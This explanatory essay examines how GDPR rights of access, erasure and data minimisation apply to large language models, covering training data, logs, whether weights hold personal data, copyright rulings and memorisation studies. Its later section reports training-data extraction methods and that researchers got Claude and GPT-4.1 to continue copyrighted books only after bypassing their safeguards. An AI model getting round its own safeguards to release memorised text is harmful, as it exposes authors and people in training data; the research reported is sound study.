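# Data protection rights and large AI models: erasure, access and data minimisation in training, logging and auditing

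## The rights in the GDPR and the places where large models keep personal data

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) is Europe's central law on what organisations may do with information about people. It gives people rights to see, correct and erase the information that organisations hold about them, and requires organisations to hold no more than they need. It applies to large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train them on enormous collections of text, much of it copied from the web and much of it about identifiable people. Developers also store conversations with users, reports of misuse and the results of safety tests, which contain personal details too.

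The GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU and to those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. An American company with European users therefore has to answer their data protection requests.

### Controllers and personal data

Most duties in the GDPR fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. *AI system development* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority CNIL, treats a developer that selects its own training data as a controller, and a contractor that builds a dataset to the developer's exact instructions as a processor. If a customer commissions a system and specifies only the goal, the developer is still the controller because it chooses the means.

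Several parties often handle the same training text. Some developers scrape websites themselves, copying pages with automated tools, and others reuse a collection that someone else scraped. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, addresses both cases in a draft text, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which was open for comments until 30 October 2026. Under the draft, the scraper and the developer are in principle each responsible for their own use of the data, and they become joint controllers if they decide the purposes and means together. A single forum post may therefore have several controllers, and its author may have to write to each of them.

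Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), another draft, information relates to a person through its content, the purpose of its use or its effect on that person. The guidelines treat a person as identifiable if someone can distinguish them from others, by means reasonably likely to be used, in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. A username can be enough, even without a name. The same information can be personal data for one holder but not for another. In the EDPB's example, a hospital sends an independent research institute extracts from patient records that do not by themselves identify anyone. Whether the institute holds personal data depends on its own means of identifying the patients.

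Personal data is still personal data after it is published, and the EDPB adds that posting something on an open web page is not consent to scraping it. Data about health, religion, political opinions, sexuality and similar matters is special category data, which a controller may process only if an exception in Article 9 applies, such as explicit consent.

The definition of personal data has been in dispute since November 2025, when the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, when the Council of the EU published its press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they wanted to keep the existing definition and that the European Parliament had yet to agree its own position.

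### The principles in Article 5

Article 5 binds controllers whether or not anyone complains. Its purpose limitation rule requires them to collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not to reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes. This rule is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because nobody fully knows its uses in advance. CNIL regards "the development and improvement of an AI system" as too broad a purpose. It wants the developer to name the type of system, such as a large language model, and the functions that are technically feasible.

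Data minimisation limits a controller to the personal data it needs for the stated purpose. CNIL and the EDPB both accept that a developer may still train on very large volumes of data. But the EDPB expects developers to define precise collection criteria before scraping, leave out sites that by their nature contain unneeded sensitive material, such as social networks used mainly by minors, and filter out data in a recognisable format, such as telephone numbers.

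Under the accuracy principle, a controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. The EDPB extends this duty to a model's output when the developer expects it to include personal data. Under the storage limitation principle, a controller may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires, though it may keep data longer for archiving in the public interest, research and statistics.

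Accountability means that the controller must be able to demonstrate compliance with the other principles. The EDPB concedes that scrapers and developers may struggle to determine whose data a collection contains, and that it is "not obvious" how they can then meet this duty, but it still holds them to it. Demonstrating compliance also requires records of what the controller collected and from where, so accountability gives controllers a reason to keep material that minimisation and storage limitation push them to discard.

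A controller also needs a legal ground. Consent is rarely practical for scraped text, because the developer has no contact with the people concerned. Private developers mostly rely on legitimate interest, which requires that the interest is lawful and specific, that the developer needs the personal data to pursue it, and that the individual's interests do not outweigh it.

### What a person can demand

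Article 15 gives people a right of access. They can ask a controller to confirm whether it is using data about them, and can get a copy of the data and information on purposes, recipients, storage periods and any known source. The copy must not harm the rights of others. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) includes extracts from training datasets in the right of access where the person needs them to exercise other rights. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed.

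Erasure, in Article 17, depends on one of six grounds:

- the controller no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them;
- the person withdraws consent and no other legal ground exists;
- the person objects successfully, or objects to direct marketing;
- the controller processed the data unlawfully;
- EU or national law requires erasure;
- the data come from an online service offered to a child on the basis of consent.

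Even then, Article 17(3) lets the controller refuse to the extent that it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair, or for legal claims. The list does not include monitoring a product for misuse or testing its safety. A company that wants to keep records for these purposes must show that one of the five exceptions covers them or that none of the six grounds for erasure applies.

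One way to obtain erasure is to object to the processing under Article 21. Where the controller relies on legitimate interest, a person can object for reasons specific to their situation, and the controller must stop processing the data unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override the person's interests or needs the data for legal claims. While the controller decides, the person can use Article 18 to restrict it to storing the data, with narrow exceptions. After any correction or erasure, Article 19 requires the controller to notify everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

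The controller has one month to reply and may add two more for complex or numerous requests, provided it explains the delay within the first month. If it refuses, it must give reasons and tell the person that they can complain to an authority or go to court.

Under Article 11, a controller that does not need to know who the people in its data are is not obliged to keep, acquire or process extra information solely to identify them for GDPR compliance. Article 11 does not forbid this, although minimisation may separately require the controller to remove identifying details. For example, CNIL says that a developer that has to blur the faces in an image collection need not keep the originals in case someone later makes a request. If the controller can demonstrate that it cannot identify a person, it must tell them so where possible. Articles 15 to 20 then cease to apply unless the person supplies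 information that makes identification possible. This exemption does not cover the right to object in Article 21, but Article 12 lets the controller refuse to act on an objection if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person.

### How developers build, run and check a model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To set them, a developer collects text, removes duplicates, stray code and low-quality pages, and stores the remainder in a uniform format. Software cuts the text into short fragments and has the model predict, again and again, which fragment comes next. After each batch of predictions an algorithm called gradient descent shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. In its simplest form the step is

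w ← w − η∇L(w)

where w stands for the weights, L for the prediction error on that batch and η for a small step size. A passage about one person influences the step for its own batch, and every later step starts from weights which that passage has already altered. Jensen, in *Data Subject Rights and Machine Learning Models*, pictures the whole process as compression: a mass of training data goes in and a trained model comes out. Developers usually continue with fine-tuning, a further round of training on smaller sets such as sample conversations.

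Once the model is in service, its weights normally stay fixed. The model takes in a user's message, the operator's instructions and any documents the system has fetched. It then computes intermediate numbers, called activations, and produces its reply one fragment at a time. The operator commonly logs the exchange.

Before a model is released, testers run it through set tasks and red teams try to provoke harmful behaviour. After release, automated filters flag suspicious conversations and staff investigate some of them. Operators keep safety records for this work, which consist of logs, flagged conversations, red-team transcripts and incident files. Some researchers also study a model's activations to learn how it arrives at its answers, and outside auditors may run the model on their own datasets.

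### One person's data in five places

In 2014, Ines Verhoeven, a hypothetical physiotherapist in Ghent, described her epilepsy on an open patient forum under a username. A local newspaper later named her in an article about a dispute with a former employer. She has since told a chatbot about a change of medication, and now asks the company that runs the chatbot and trained its model to erase everything it holds about her.

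The forum post and the article are both stored as readable text in the company's training collection, so staff who find them can delete them. Finding them may be hard. CNIL describes a scraped collection so large that keyword searches are impractical. It suggests that the developer ask for the addresses of the relevant pages and index its collection by address, though the index is not compulsory. Ines can supply the article's address and her old username. The company must have reasonable doubts before it can ask for proof that the post is hers.

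Deleting personal data from ordinary systems is also difficult. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports that 32 authorities examined 764 controllers of many kinds and rated overall compliance "average". Half of the authorities raised concerns about back-ups, where many controllers had no specific procedure for erasure requests and waited for old copies to expire or be overwritten. The training collection may also have back-ups, and the company must notify any other developers that hold copies.

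**The weights** contain no entry for Ines that staff could look up, because training spreads the influence of each passage across them. CNIL notes that methods for tracing that influence are still being researched. Staff can give the model the opening of the newspaper article and check whether it continues with the real text. A match suggests that the model has retained something, but it may also have produced a plausible detail from patterns in other data. A failure to match does not prove that it retained nothing. Staff also cannot delete Ines's information from the weights as they would delete a record. CNIL considers retraining on a corrected collection the most effective remedy, and output filters a fallback that leaves the weights unchanged. Jensen thinks retraining from scratch is unlikely for large language models. Techniques for removing one person's influence without full retraining,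 known as machine unlearning, are still developing. Whether weights count as personal data at all is contested.

**Search and retrieval stores.** Many chatbots look up documents, either on the web or in a database that the operator has loaded, and add them to the user's message. If the article is in such a database, staff can search for it and remove it. The chatbot might describe Ines's employment dispute accurately even if the weights hold nothing about it, so she could easily blame the wrong component. She could also write to the wrong controller. If a business customer added the database, CNIL would send her to that customer. If the chatbot searches the live web, the chatbot company cannot remove the article from the newspaper's site, and the newspaper can invoke freedom of expression.

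The company can find Ines's own conversation logs through her account and delete them, except for copies in back-ups. One of her patients mentioned her by name under a different account, and the company could find that only by searching the text. If an automated filter flagged her message about medication as a possible sign of self-harm, a copy may also be in a separate case file with a reviewer's notes, perhaps without her account number. Staff can delete the file if they can still connect it to her. The legal question is harder, because the company may want to keep the file to improve the filter and would have to justify that under the grounds and exceptions in Article 17.

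**Activations and audit datasets.** The activations computed from Ines's messages are normally discarded soon after the reply, but researchers sometimes save them for study. They are saved as a table of numbers without names, so a search for her finds nothing unless the researchers kept a label linking each row to its source text. With that label, they can find and delete her rows. Her data is usually easier to find in an audit dataset, which consists of readable text or records. If the auditor has replaced names with codes, finding her requires the key that matches codes to names. If the auditor works outside the company, the copy is held outside it too.

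Deletion would help Ines because text that the company no longer holds cannot leak from its servers, and text that it removes before training cannot turn up in the next model's answers. The EDPB also warns that models can infer new facts about people by combining training data about them with data about others. But the company has reasons to keep the same material. It cannot retrain a corrected model without the collected text. Its investigators cannot find out how a user got dangerous instructions if the conversation is gone, and an auditor checking whether the model repeats medical details needs real details to compare with its output.

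Some of this retention would help Ines herself. CNIL suggests that a controller that still has the training data first search it for the person, then test whether the model has stored what the search found. But CNIL also accepts that a controller that cannot identify people need not keep training data just to answer their requests. A company that deletes its training data early therefore removes one source of risk to Ines, but it also loses the best way to tell her whether the model has retained anything about her epilepsy.

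## Does a trained model itself contain personal data?

If the weights contain personal data about Ines, her rights of access and erasure apply to them, and the company also needs a legal ground for keeping, copying or selling the model. If they contain none, the company can deal with its training collection, logs and case files and leave the model as it is. The answer also determines whether a hospital that downloads a model onto its own server has become a controller of data about millions of strangers or has only installed software.

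European data protection authorities disagree about whether a trained model contains personal data. Denmark's authority held in 2023 that a model as such does not, and compared it to a statistical report that gives only aggregated results. *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a July 2024 discussion paper from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, cites the Danish view and defends the same conclusion at length. Ireland's authority then asked for a common European position. The EDPB replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that some models contain personal data and that authorities must decide case by case. Neither the Hamburg paper nor the EDPB opinion binds a court.

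### The Hamburg argument

The Commissioner distinguishes the language model from the system around it, and the claim covers only the model. A chatbot also has an interface, filters and often a search tool, which may well handle personal data.

It starts with tokens, the numbered fragments in which a model takes in text. They are usually longer than a letter and shorter than a word. A typical tokeniser divides the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied) into "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. None of these fragments is specific to Mia Müller. "Ogen" also ends the word "personenbezogen" (relating to a person), and "gel" followed by "b" makes "gelb" (yellow).

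The model's weights encode how likely tokens are to follow one another in different contexts. After "Mü", for instance, "ller" is more likely than "he", which would make "Mühe" (effort). The Commissioner regards this as a pattern of the German language, not as information about a woman called Mia Müller. The model has no entry for her name, and a chatbot generates the name anew each time it writes it. The Commissioner also rejects a comparison with encryption, because a key can restore the whole original from an encrypted file and a model has no such key.

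The legal step depends on the GDPR's requirement that personal data relate to a person. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has counted IP addresses, examination answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data. In the Hamburg Commissioner's reading, each of these pointed to or described a particular person. An IP address connects online activity with someone's device, and an examiner uses a candidate's answers to assess that candidate. The Commissioner argues that tokens and the relations between them do neither. If nothing in the weights relates to a person, even a skilled attacker could not find personal data in them.

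Models do sometimes reproduce text from their training data, but the Commissioner argues that a plausible detail may match that data by coincidence and that extracting text deliberately takes expertise and time. Checking that the extracted text is genuine also requires access to the training data, which developers rarely publish. One research team put the cost of its attack at 200 dollars, but the Commissioner objects that this covered only the queries, not the researchers' labour or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. Getting round a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany. Under the Court's case law, a means of identifying someone does not count if the law forbids it or if it takes disproportionate effort.

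The paper puts its conclusions as three theses:

1. Storing a language model is not processing of personal data, although a system that uses the model may process them, above all in its output.
2. People cannot direct requests for access, correction or erasure at the model, but they can direct them at the system's input and output.
3. Developers must obey the GDPR during training and respect people's rights over the training data, but a breach at that stage does not make later use of the model unlawful.

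On this view, Ines could have her forum post removed from the training collection and demand that the operator correct any false statements the chatbot made about her, but she would have no rights over the model's weights.

### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

The EDPB starts from the possibility that personal data survive training in another form. The weights may have "absorbed" them as mathematical objects that look nothing like the original text but from which someone can still recover it. A few models exist for this purpose, such as one that a developer has fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate that person's voice, and the EDPB never treats these as anonymous. Any other model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data went into the training:

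- the likelihood that someone extracts personal data about them directly from the model, with little or no use of its query interface;
- the likelihood that someone obtains such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

Authorities have to consider all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify people. Which means are reasonably likely depends on how unusual the training records are, who can access the model, what further information those people have or could obtain and at what cost, and what current technology allows. The EDPB accepts that a model open only to a company's own employees may need less testing than one that anyone can download.

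*Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018), which the EDPB cites, suggested that the law might classify some models as personal data because attackers can recover training data from them.

The developer has to supply the evidence. The EDPB tells authorities to look at which sources the developer chose and excluded, whether it considered anonymous or pseudonymised data, and how it filtered out irrelevant personal details. They should also look at the training method, especially whether it used differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record can influence the weights much. Output filters count towards the second likelihood but don't protect against someone who has the weights.

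The EDPB also lists attacks a developer might run against its own model, including attempts to make it repeat training text, reconstruct records or infer whether a particular record was in the training data. It wants to know who ran each test, when, how and with what result. It also asks for the ratio of training data to the number of weights, since a model with many weights and little data has more room to store individual records. Passing these tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. If the documentation does not convince the authority that the measures worked, the authority can find a breach of accountability even if it has not extracted any data from the model.

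Developers have to show that something is very unlikely for every person in a dataset, often without being able to name those people. The Hamburg view would spare them this work. But only the developer has the weights, the training data and the staff to run the tests, so if Ines had to supply the proof, she would in practice lose.

### When the training was unlawful

The two authorities also disagree about models trained on data that the developer had no legal ground to use. The Hamburg Commissioner holds that only the developer is responsible for such a breach, and that it never affects whether the model may lawfully be used. The EDPB distinguishes three situations.

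If the model retains personal data and its developer also deploys it, the authority has to examine whether training and use are separate operations with separate purposes. If the developer relies on legitimate interest, it must expect the unlawful training to weigh against it in the balancing test. An order to delete the unlawfully used data would also prevent the developer from using them later.

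If a model retains personal data and a different company deploys it, that company has to check beforehand where the data came from and whether an authority or court has already found an infringement. The EDPB expects a closer check where the risk to people is greater. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law, but the EDPB does not accept this declaration as conclusive.

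If a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the earlier breach does not make that operation unlawful. The authority can still penalise the training, and the GDPR still covers any personal data that users type in. The EDPB therefore reaches the same result as Hamburg, but only for a model that has passed the anonymity test.

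Data protection authorities can impose a fine, temporarily restrict processing, or order the erasure of part or all of the training dataset or of the model itself. The EDPB wants them to consider first whether a measure is proportionate, including whether the developer could retrain the model instead. National law may go further. Italy's data protection code, for example, forbids the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

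### Fragments and reliable output

No single token relates to Mia Müller, but this doesn't show that the model contains no personal data about her. A text file about her also consists of numbers that stand for letters, and none of those numbers relates to her on its own. The EDPB likewise notes that information can relate to a person even in a coded form that hides the connection. The example of "Mü" and "ller" also understates what a language model does. The model computes the probability of the next token from all the text before it, which can be very long and may fit only one person, even though a pair of tokens fits thousands.

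For a passage of n tokens, t₁ to tₙ, the probability that the model produces it after a prompt c is

P(t₁, …, tₙ | c) = P(t₁ | c) × P(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | c, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Suppose the sentence about Ines's dispute with her employer is 20 tokens long and the prompt is the opening of the newspaper article. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, it will produce the sentence about once in a million attempts, but at 0.99 it will do so in about 82 per cent of attempts. The weights hold only relations between tokens in both cases, but at the higher probability a reader can extract the sentence almost as reliably as from a file. The fact that the model stores text in fragments therefore does not settle whether it contains the sentence.

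The missing key does not help much either. The Commissioner is right that nobody can restore the whole training collection from the weights, but Ines is asking about one fact about herself. A model could retain the fact that she has epilepsy even if nearly all of the collection were lost in training.

The warning about coincidence is harder to dismiss. If a tester's prompt already mentions epilepsy, an answer that mentions it too doesn't show that the model contains that fact. A model might also guess the name of Ines's former employer because one clinic employs most of the physiotherapists in Ghent. The EDPB's test also covers inaccurate data that a model has inferred statistically, and the output "Ines Verhoeven was dismissed for theft" would certainly be personal data. But a model can write a false sentence about any name a user types in. If every sentence it could write counted as data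 in the weights, every model would contain data about everyone, and the word "contain" would no longer be useful. The EDPB avoids this by limiting its test to people whose data the developer used in training, so the link between the training text and the output has to be more than chance.

In its paper, the Hamburg Commissioner doubts that anything extractable from a model would be personal data, yet advises organisations that run a model on their own servers to prevent the extraction of personal information. This precaution is sensible, but it is easier to explain if the weights sometimes contain personal data.

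### Whose means of identification count

The Commissioner's point about disproportionate effort depends on who makes the effort. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar problem in *EDPS v SRB* (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 4 September 2025). After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on possible compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, each with a code that only the Board could match to a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU bodies, found that Deloitte had received personal data and that the Board should have told the commenters about it.

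The Court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. The comments remained personal data for the Board, but they might not be for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify who wrote the comments by other means, such as cross-checking. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, calls this a relative approach. The Board still lost on its duty to inform people, because that duty arises when the controller collects the data and depends on whom the controller can identify at that point. The judgment interprets a separate regulation for EU bodies, but the Court reads its definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's.

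Applied to weights, this reasoning weakens the Hamburg argument most for the company that trained the model, which is the case that matters to Ines. The obstacles on the Commissioner's list mainly affect outsiders. The developer has or had the training data, so it can check whether an output is genuine. It also employs people who know how to test models, and it commits no crime by testing its own. The Hamburg argument is stronger for the hospital with a downloaded copy, which lacks the training data and may be unable to tell a memorised fact from an invented one. The Court also accepted that duties which presuppose identification cannot fall on an organisation that cannot identify anyone.

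Publishing the weights changes the developer's position again. In the full judgment, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, the Court recalled from an earlier case about vehicle data that impersonal data can become personal when a controller makes them available to others who have the means to identify someone. The data are then personal for the recipients and, indirectly, for the controller. A developer that releases weights to the public cannot know who will download them or what those people already know about Ines. Openly released weights are therefore anonymous only if even the most capable of the likely users could not identify someone from them.

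In the same ruling, the Court also treated a link through content as enough for information to "relate to" a person, without a further link through purpose or effect. Someone's opinion, for example, is necessarily linked to that person. The Hamburg paper's test, a targeted association with an individual, seems stricter. A forum post in which Ines describes her own illness relates to her by its content, whatever purpose the stored copy serves. But the comments in the Banco Popular case were ordinary text with a code attached, and nobody doubted that Deloitte had the text. The Court did not consider whether a model's numerical weights have content of that kind.

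### What copyright courts have decided about weights

Courts have come closer to that question in copyright cases, because copyright owners also need to know whether a model contains their works. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled on a claim by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, against OpenAI over song lyrics by nine well-known authors. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court treated memorisation in the model as reproduction, separate from the reproduction in the chatbot's answers. An exception in EU copyright law lets people copy works for text and data mining, which is automated analysis that looks for patterns. The court applied this exception to preparing the training data but not to the memorised lyrics.

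The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* records that the court found the lyrics "reproducibly contained" in versions 4 and 4o of ChatGPT, although the models store no lyrics as text. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes probabilities "often close to 100%" for the tokens of memorised passages, the range in which the calculation above predicts reliable reproduction. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* and its case notes explain that the court held OpenAI responsible for both the storage and the output, rejecting the company's argument that users were responsible for what the chatbot produced.

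The same court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026, in a case about six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court inferred copying because people could get the originals out of the model. The court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 recording, which discards some detail but keeps the work recognisable. This comparison is consistent with Jensen's description of training as compression. According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de, OpenAI's appeal was still open at the end of July 2026 and the Suno judgment was not yet binding.

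In London, the High Court ruled largely against the picture agency Getty Images in November 2025 in its case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Part of the claim failed because the acts in question took place outside the United Kingdom. The Freelance describes the Suno ruling as directly contradicting the English one on whether the model itself copies its training material. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty's challenge was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

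Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the Munich court mistook a side effect of training for copying and stretched the meaning of reproduction too far. Szpunar (2026), an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice before it rules, also takes a more permissive view of training in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*. The case concerns a Hungarian publisher's claim that Google's Gemini chatbot reused its news articles. He considers that training involves reproducing works but that the text and data mining exception generally permits it. He gives this view only for completeness, since he regards the questions about training as hypothetical in that case. The Court has not yet ruled. This is the first case on generative AI to reach the Court, so it has never decided whether weights contain personal data.

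For data protection, the most useful part of the Munich rulings is the factual finding that a work can be recoverable from weights that hold no separate copy of it. The legal conclusions apply poorly to data protection. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release on Szpunar's advice, says that a press publisher's right covers the form of expression and not the facts in an article. Ines is concerned about the facts. A paraphrase of her diagnosis would harm her as much as a quotation, even if no publisher could object to it. A model may therefore contain personal data without infringing any copyright, or it may reproduce a song that reveals nothing about any living person.

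Copyright law also has no equivalent of the relative approach in *EDPS v SRB*. A copy of a song is a copy whoever holds it, while the same weights might be personal data for the developer but not for the hospital. The exceptions differ too, as permission to mine text under copyright law does not give a controller a legal ground under the GDPR. The Munich court kept personal claims apart from copyright. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) notes that the court dismissed GEMA's claim under the German right of personality, which was based on the chatbot attributing altered lyrics to the wrong people. Well-known lyrics also appear on many web pages, whereas Ines wrote her forum post once, so success in extracting the songs is weak evidence that anyone could extract the post.

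### What legal argument leaves to measurement

The Court of Justice could settle several of these disputes in one judgment. It could decide whether information in weights "relates to" a person when a prompt reliably produces it, whose means of identification count, and whether the developer or the person bears the burden of proof. Legal texts alone would not show whether a particular model contains the fact that Ines has epilepsy. That depends on how often the model produces the fact without a search tool or a hint in the prompt, and on whether it does so more often than a similar model that never saw her post. The effort required also matters, since making a million attempts to extract the fact may be beyond a curious neighbour but easy for a company with automated tools.

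The EDPB gives no figure for an "insignificant" likelihood, and its test concerns the model as a whole. A model that reveals one person's address is not anonymous, but this does not show that it holds anything about Ines. A low average rate of extraction does not make a model anonymous, because the likelihood must be insignificant for every person. If a developer trained a model on data about 100 million people and it retained extractable facts about one in a million of them, the model would fail the test for 100 people. A random sample of a few thousand people would almost certainly include none of them.

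## Experiments that measure what models memorise about people

Researchers test what a language model has memorised in three main ways. They prompt it with part of a training text and check whether it continues with the rest, plant marked text in the training data and look for it afterwards, or run a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training data.

The usual version of the first experiment splits 100 tokens of known training text in half. The model receives the first 50 tokens (about 38 words), called the prefix, and the test succeeds if it exactly reproduces the other 50, called the suffix. The method works poorly on chatbots, which tend to reply to text rather than continue it.

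Canaries are strings that researchers plant in training data, such as a random number or the biography of an invented person. Researchers choose how many copies of each canary to include and keep some canaries out for comparison, so they can show that training caused the model to produce the text. But they have to train a model for the purpose, usually a fairly small one.

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular text, and it doesn't require the model to reproduce that text. The simplest version measures the model's prediction error on the text, because models tend to make smaller errors on text they have trained on. Some text is easy to predict anyway, so the tester also needs similar text from outside the training data for comparison.

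Carlini and colleagues introduced canaries in 2019 and recovered secrets such as credit card numbers from neural networks. In 2021 they extracted hundreds of training passages from OpenAI's GPT-2 (*Loss Landscape Poisoning*, 2026). In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT while it was in public use. They could not see OpenAI's training data, so they counted only outputs of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text OpenAI had probably trained on (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, *Extracting books from production language models*, 2026).

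### How the number of attempts changes the result

A model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a training passage once and something else the next time. Probabilistic extraction accounts for this by calculating the probability of the whole suffix instead of checking a single answer. Researchers with access to the weights can do this without generating any text.

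If one attempt succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

where (1 − q)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails. Suppose q is 0.001. Ten attempts then succeed about 1 per cent of the time, 100 attempts about 9.5 per cent, 1,000 attempts about 63 per cent and 3,000 attempts about 95 per cent.

This makes the EDPB's requirement of an "insignificant" likelihood hard to apply. A developer could correctly report a likelihood of 0.1 per cent for one attempt, and an authority 63 per cent for a script that makes a thousand. The authority would have to decide how many attempts someone is reasonably likely to make. That number may be small for a paid service that limits use, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can make as many attempts as their computer allows.

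The formula can overstate the risk to Ines, because a stranger who generates a thousand answers about her diagnosis may not know which one is right. It can also understate the risk, because other methods can need fewer attempts than random sampling. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, note that a deterministic method can often recover a passage almost word for word in a single try, even when random sampling would produce it only about once in a thousand attempts.

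### Whole books from open and commercial models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models with public weights, using 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles. They moved a 100-token window through each book about ten characters at a time and counted a suffix as extracted if the model's probability of generating it was at least 0.001.

Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. At a much stricter threshold, a probability of at least 50 per cent, the researchers could extract 43 per cent of the first Harry Potter book and 0.12 per cent of the novel *Sandman Slim*. When they tested books published after the model's training, no passage came close to the threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations.

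An average rate is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has memorised any particular text. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) cites an estimate that models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training data verbatim. Even at 0.1 per cent, the memorised text could include Ines's newspaper article.

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because outsiders cannot see the weights and the companies add safeguards. In August and September 2025 Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four chatbots. They supplied the opening of a book, asked the model to continue and, if it did, kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. In their best runs on the first Harry Potter book they recovered 95.8 per cent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5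 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. Most experiments across all the books recovered 10 per cent or less.

The researchers used different settings for each model, so these figures cannot be used to rank the models. Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request, whereas Claude and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. GPT-4.1 then refused to continue after the first chapter. Its 4 per cent shows what the service released under this test, and the weights may hold much more of the book.

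### Telling memory from prediction

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, completes a passage merely because the passage is predictable. It used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the model's training data and 5,000 from articles dated after the training cutoff.

With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.5 per cent of the training passages and about 1.8 per cent of the later ones. Prediction could therefore account for roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions. The true share may be higher, since the later articles may describe events that the model could not have anticipated. With 50-token suffixes, the model completed 0.74 per cent of the training passages and only one of the later ones, which contained text from the training data.

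Long matches are therefore good evidence of memorisation, but most facts about people are short. "Has epilepsy" is only a few tokens. To test whether a model has memorised Ines's diagnosis, the company would need to ask the same question about her and about comparable people who are not in the training data. Suppose the model names epilepsy in 3 per cent of its answers about invented physiotherapists in Ghent. If the rate for Ines is also 3 per cent, the test gives no evidence that the model has memorised her diagnosis. If her rate is 30 per cent, the model has probably learned something about her.

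The same kind of comparison can reveal memorised text that nobody could extract by repeated prompting. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired older books from Llama 3.1 70B's training data with newer books by the same authors. After they removed quotations from older works, no 50-token passage in the newer books had a probability above a ceiling that ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. They treated passages in the older books as memorised if they exceeded this ceiling.

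By this measure the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3 per cent of the book was in passages at least 95 per cent likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to reach the same likelihood, which at a thousand attempts a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The EDPB's test concerns the likelihood of extraction, so a model could hold a measurable trace of Ines's forum post and still count as anonymous.

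Cooper and colleagues make no claim about a passage that falls below their threshold, because another prompt or method might still bring it out.

### What makes memorisation more likely

Famous books differ from obscure ones in many ways, so comparing them cannot easily show why a model memorises one text and not another. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied this question with canaries, which are passages planted in the training data to test memorisation. They trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination of model size and data size, they trained one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with passages added. The additions included court cases, chats and artificial biographies that each contained nine details, such as a birthday and an email address. The researchers randomly assigned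 each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data.

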